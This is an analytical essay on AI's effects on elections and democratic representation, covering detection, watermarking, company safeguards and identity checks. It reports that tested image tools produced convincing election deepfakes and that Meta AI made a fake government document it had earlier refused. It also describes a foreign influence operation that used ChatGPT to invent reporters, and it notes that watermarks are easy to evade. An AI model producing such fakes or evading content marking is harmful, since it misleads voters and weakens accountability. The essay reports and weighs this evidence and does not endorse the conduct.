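About half the world's population had the chance to vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators predicted that AI would disrupt them. Jackson and Woolley (2025) look back at these elections in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*. People did use AI, and the essay's Portuguese edition lists fake news sites that published AI-written stories, chatbots that impersonated politicians, and videos in which dead national leaders endorsed candidates. But Jackson and Woolley agree with sceptics who doubt that a greater volume of such content makes much difference, because the internet was already saturated and persuading people of what they already believe takes no technical sophistication.

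Simon and Altay also conclude that the predicted effects did not appear in 2024, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered more. They add that campaigning of any kind has little effect. Candidates, parties and groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, yet a review of 40 field experiments had estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on candidate choice in general elections. In another experiment, removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no measurable effect on their turnout or their feelings about the candidates. An AI-written post would have to be much more persuasive than a professional advertisement to matter.

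The evidence from 2024 is strong only against the large effects that people had predicted. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, because nobody can rerun an election without AI to compare the results, and a small effect can decide a close race.

Less is known about the US midterms of 3 November 2026. Before the vote, *AI and the Future of American Politics*, published on Schneier's website, warned that the most important uses of AI might not come to light until 2027 or later. Two weeks after the vote, Tadepalli (2026) wrote in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency could get the technology. That counts against a dramatic effect but doesn't rule out a covert campaign, since the Russian operation of 2016 took much longer than two weeks to document.

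Jackson and Woolley think the serious dangers will develop more slowly. They expect politicians to use AI to talk to the public and to gather its opinions, which would weaken the exchange between citizens and officials that representation depends on. Kreps and Kriner feared that outsiders would corrupt this exchange, but in this case officials would do it themselves. Jackson and Woolley also expect AI to concentrate wealth and power until only the appearance of democracy is left. Their third danger is that chatbots will take readers and revenue from news organisations that are already struggling. This directly affects accountability, because somebody has to report what officials did. If a town's only newspaper closes, voters may know nothing about their council, even if nobody lies to them.

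### Whether people stop believing true things

Kreps and Kriner's argument about trust depends only on people starting to doubt accurate reports too once they know fakes are common. Simon and Altay cite a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. But worrying about fakes in general is different from disbelieving a particular news story.

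An experiment on 897 Canadian adults comes closer to testing the argument. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed some participants videos explaining generative AI and then measured how much they believed online news. Learning about the technology made people find news less believable. Kreps and Kriner feared this reaction, though it would be good if people became suspicious only of false stories. A single experiment cannot show whether the suspicion lasts or spreads to government, as the essay predicts.

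The participants grew more doubtful after learning about generative AI. This is a problem for anyone who warns about AI, including Kreps and Kriner, and for media-literacy training, which tries to make people more careful about what they read. Simon, Altay and Mercier had already written in 2023 that excessive warnings could reduce trust in accurate news.

People misled by AI do not seem to become more suspicious. In the conspiracy experiments, participants trusted AI more after a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory than after one had argued against it. Kreps and Kriner expect the same flood of fakes to cause both deception and distrust, but people who believe a fake have no reason to doubt anything because of it, so distrust has to come from fakes that people catch or hear about. Both harms can still occur at once, since one voter may believe a fake while another hears about it on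 the news and starts to doubt real videos.

Politicians can exploit that doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. The essay doesn't mention this tactic, although it would damage accountability more directly than general cynicism. A voter who dismisses a genuine recording of a senator taking a bribe loses information needed to hold the senator accountable. Simon, Altay and Mercier found only limited evidence that the tactic works for politicians, and argue that its success depends more on partisanship and existing trust in the speaker than on technology. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about groping women, years before ChatGPT existed. Still, such a denial is easier to believe when anyone can fake a recording at home.

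## The proposed safeguards and how they have fared

Kreps and Kriner end their essay by calling for software that detects AI text, AI companies that take responsibility for what their models produce, and readers who know what to look for. Detection software and reader literacy both depend on AI text being recognisable, and readers find it harder to recognise now than they did in 2023.

### Detection software

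A language model writes by picking likely words, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word in a letter is. Others learn the patterns typical of human and AI writing from large collections of both. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as AI-written. A lower cut-off catches more AI letters but also wrongly flags more letters written by people. Kreps and Kriner compare these tools to Turnitin, the plagiarism checker that teachers use, and call them a partial solution.

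In their Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner say that detectors can reach an accuracy of close to 90%. Suppose an office receives 10,000 letters, AI wrote 500 of them, and the detector is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It flags 450 of the AI letters, but also 950 of the 9,500 that people wrote. About two thirds of the 1,400 flagged letters are therefore genuine, and an office that discarded them would mostly be ignoring constituents. If AI had written half the letters, only one flagged letter in ten would be genuine. The detector's flags are therefore more reliable during a flood of AI letters, which is the case that worries Kreps and Kriner most.

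Real detectors have been both worse and better than the one in the example. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023, three months before the essay came out, because of its low accuracy. It had caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. At those rates, 87% of the flagged letters in the example would be genuine. Detectors have improved a lot since. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector they tested made very few errors on passages of medium length or longer. With an error rate of 1%, about one flagged letter in six would be genuine. A detector that accurate could warn an office that something odd is going on, but would not justify throwing letters away unread.

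The Brookings article also presented watermarking as somewhat promising. Watermarking hides a statistical signal in the text as the model writes it. In one common scheme, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured halves. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 would. A watermarked text of the same length might have 140, which would almost never happen by chance.

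Watermarking works only if the company that runs the model applies it and the sender doesn't alter the text. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, note that many current techniques are easy to circumvent and that some researchers argue strong watermarking is provably impossible. They expect it to deter only fairly unsophisticated senders. A propagandist can also run an open-weight model on their own computer and leave the watermark out. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* still includes watermarking among its proposed guardrails for ballot initiatives, and it may be worth having to catch senders who don't try to evade it.

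### A real constituent with a chatbot

A legislator wants to know whether a real constituent holds the view in a letter, but even a perfect detector could only show whether AI wrote the letter. If a pensioner asks ChatGPT to turn her complaint about a bus route into a polite letter, the detector would flag it even though she is a real constituent. The abstract of *How AI Threatens Democracy* mentions that help with drafting letters to officials could bolster civic engagement.

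A detector can just as easily miss fraudulent comments that AI didn't write. The firms that faked comments on net neutrality in 2017 put stolen names on text written without generative AI, so a detector would not have flagged the comments. And as more people use chatbots for everyday writing, an office can infer less about who sent a letter from the fact that AI wrote it.

### What the companies promised

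Kreps and Kriner thought AI companies were recognizing their responsibility for what appears on their products faster than social media companies had. They welcomed the voluntary commitments that seven firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The firms promised, among other things, to test their models before release and to develop ways of marking AI content. Other companies signed later, but there were no penalties for breaking the promises. In 2025, researchers scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average was only about half of the available points. The promise to mark content covered only audio and visual material, so even if every company had kept it, it would not have helped legislators identify AI-written mail.

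The essay also praised OpenAI for working with outside researchers to "democratize" the values in its models. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public input, then set up an internal team to continue the work. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and had changed some of its written rules as a result. OpenAI does consult the public, but it decides whom to ask and which answers to adopt, so "democratize" overstates the public's role.

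The Brennan Center tested the companies' election safeguards between February and August 2026, and again that October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure. But half of the chatbots' answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), a discussion with Lawrence Norden, who helped write the study.

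Safeguards on images, audio and video were much weaker. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes. One chatbot, Grok, replied that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran the tests on six image generators in October and found real improvement only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had begun to answer such requests with obvious cartoons. Google's Gemini had dropped the visible watermark it used in the spring, and Meta AI produced a fake government document that it had refused to make in April. OpenAI's improvement suggests that the problem is partly a lack of will, since a competitor with similar technology could presumably do the same.

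California has started to replace voluntary commitments with law. Its AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to embed data in AI-generated images that identifies them as AI-generated, but it does not require one company's tools to read another's labels. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots do not check for the labels. In the earlier tests, most had also failed to recognise fakes, including some they had made themselves. Like the voluntary commitments, the law does not cover text.

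Companies can do more about misuse of their own services. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. OpenAI acted after some legitimate outlets had already published the stories, but it alone could see what the operatives were typing. No company can monitor an open-weight model that a propagandist runs on their own machine.

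Chatbots have also become a fairly good source of practical voting information. According to Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026), Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that 92% to 95% of answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. At those rates, thousands of people would still get wrong answers if a hundred thousand asked. In nearly 1,000 responses collected between the fall of 2025 and the winter of 2026, the States United Democracy Center (2026) found that AI platforms sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company has tried to fix this by building in data from Democracy Works, which compiles voting information with state and local officials.

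### Learning to spot AI text

Kreps and Kriner advise readers to study how ChatGPT writes. They found its writing formulaic, like a five-paragraph school essay. Their example is ChatGPT's correct but bland answer to a question about where the United States keeps its missile silos.

This advice is now a poor guide, because models can write in almost any style and many people write blandly without using AI. It was optimistic even in 2023, since readers in Kreps's experiments three years earlier could rarely tell GPT-2's news stories from human ones. Summerfield and colleagues cite later research in which people sometimes could not distinguish AI-generated tweets, faces, audio and video from real ones.

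Legislators have better clues than most readers because they know their districts. Some told Kreps and Kriner after the experiment that they recognise how people in West Virginia or New Hampshire talk. The Brookings article advised staff to look for blunders, such as the "single father" named Rebecca, and for a lack of local detail. It predicted that blunders would become rarer as models improved, and they have. Local detail is a weak test because anyone can get it by naming the district when asking a chatbot for a letter, and a real constituent writing about abortion or taxes has little reason to mention local events.

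The essay's other advice, to cross-check anything dubious with other outlets, has held up better because it doesn't depend on knowing who or what wrote a claim. Training of this kind can work. In a trial published in 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed Americans tips that Facebook had promoted for spotting false news, and they became about a quarter better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones. But part of the benefit wore off within weeks, and the tips also made people slightly more doubtful about the mainstream headlines. Summerfield and colleagues warn that teaching people about deepfakes can have the same side effect, and the Canadian experiment by Tulin and colleagues found it for generative AI. Good training therefore has to teach people when to believe something as well as when to doubt it, and researchers should measure both.

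Many readers will leave the checking to a chatbot. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT agreed with human fact-checkers about 70% of the time on more than 20,000 news items, apparently by judging what sounded plausible. In another, people were as likely to believe and share stories ChatGPT had flagged as false as stories it had supposedly verified. The Brennan Center found that today's chatbots are much better at rebutting familiar election myths. But they may well give a confident wrong answer when asked whether a photo is real.

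### Checking who sent it

Officials can avoid having to recognise AI text by checking who sent it. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* recommends identity attestations, which are claims about a person from an issuer that others trust, such as a driving licence. Each kind has a drawback. Estonia's digital identity links voting, tax and other services efficiently, but no technical barrier stops the government from misusing it. Iris scans are hard to forge but cannot be replaced if stolen. Logging in through a Google account is easy but only as reliable as Google's checks. In networks where people vouch for one another, fake accounts can do the same. The paper favours combining several kinds, and warns that governments may instead build central systems that could themselves endanger democracy.

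A legislator's office needs a much simpler safeguard, such as sending a confirmation request to the phone number or address it has on file for a constituent and counting the letter only after a reply. This would have stopped most of the campaigns that used real people's names without permission, which a check against the voter roll would have missed. The office would need to send the request when the letter arrives, because few of the supposed senders replied when South Coast staff asked them afterwards. Some genuine writers would give up at the extra step, and people who fear retaliation might not want to identify themselves.

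Congress has considered a lighter check for federal rulemaking. According to The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), the bill passed the House in May 2024 and reached the Senate calendar. The Senate never voted on it. A House Republican introduced a new version, H.R. 9643, in July 2026, and a House committee approved it 24 to 19 on 22 July, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026).

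The text put to the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), sensibly separates the question of who submitted a comment from the question of who wrote it. Agencies would have to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. They would also have to label mass comments, meaning large organised batches of identical or "substantively identical" ones. AI-written comments would remain legal, and each agency would set its own policy on how to consider them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have two years to recommend how to identify them, so the bill does not depend on a reliable method already existing.

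The requirement for a human sender would have hindered the student who automated his net neutrality comments in 2017. It would do less to stop a person who submits comments under stolen names, because showing that a sender is human does not confirm the sender's identity. The labels may also miss AI campaigns. Software can easily find copies of one paragraph, but agencies would have to decide whether a thousand differently worded letters with the same argument are "substantively identical". If they decide that they are, they might also label letters from people who simply agree with each other. The bill covers only federal agencies, so it would not have helped the South Coast board.

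Officials can also pay less attention to the volume of letters, as the Brookings article suggested. This suits agencies, which are supposed to weigh arguments anyway. Legislators, however, would lose information they used to get from the number of letters, and constituents who expect officials to ignore their letters may stop writing. Schiff and colleagues designed a survey experiment to test whether knowing about AI-written mail discourages people from writing.

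Town meetings restore some of the effort that letters used to require, because a language model cannot attend in a constituent's place. Like the people who wrote letters, those who attend are not typical of the district. Holding more meetings mostly takes a legislator's time, which is scarcer in large districts.

### Using AI to listen

The essay closes with the hope that legislators could use AI to sort their constituents' concerns and so better reflect the public's wishes. Kreps had already studied the related use of AI to answer constituents' mail. According to The GovLab, she and Maurice Jakesch showed people different replies to a constituent's message. Some were ordinary human replies or generic boilerplate, some came from a person working with AI, and others came from AI with or without close human oversight. Participants rated the legislator's trustworthiness. The researchers told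 some of them which replies AI had drafted.

Boilerplate replies did poorly, while all the replies that involved AI increased trust, especially when a person was also involved. In a second experiment, Kreps and Jakesch compared good AI replies with irrelevant ones, because the models of the time often made mistakes. They cautioned against overstating the results. According to the abstract of Kreps's talk at Stanford HAI, disclosure and human accountability matter when officials use these tools.

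Legislators need better ways to respond to constituents. Neblo (2025) told a House committee that newsletters, social media posts and automated replies are not satisfying them. But a warm, relevant reply can increase trust in a legislator who never read the letter, and that trust is undeserved. The GovLab similarly objects that better replies do not show whether politicians will take in what people tell them. Using AI to sort and summarise letters would come closer to listening, but Kreps and Jakesch did not test that.

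Summerfield and colleagues argue more broadly that each kind of risk AI poses to democracy comes with a corresponding opportunity. For example, models that could flood voters with falsehoods could also check facts, and models that could overwhelm public offices could also help officials understand what people want. Experiments support some of this. In one study, members of a group with differing opinions preferred statements written by AI to statements written by people. In another, AI suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted the suggestions about two thirds of the time and came away with more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. Summerfield and colleagues think that AI could eventually summarise the views of thousands of citizens and show how both minorities and the majority see a decision.

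Legislatures' ability to use AI to understand constituents does not cancel the risk of fake letters. One person can send them immediately, while a legislature has to buy the software, train its staff and want to know what constituents think. An article from Purdue University reports that even with easy AI tools, politics remains out of reach for many people who have historically had little say. AI summaries can also leave out essential details or distort what people meant. If half the letters are fake, even an accurate summary will still misrepresent public opinion, so an office would have to check who sent them before using AI to summarize them.
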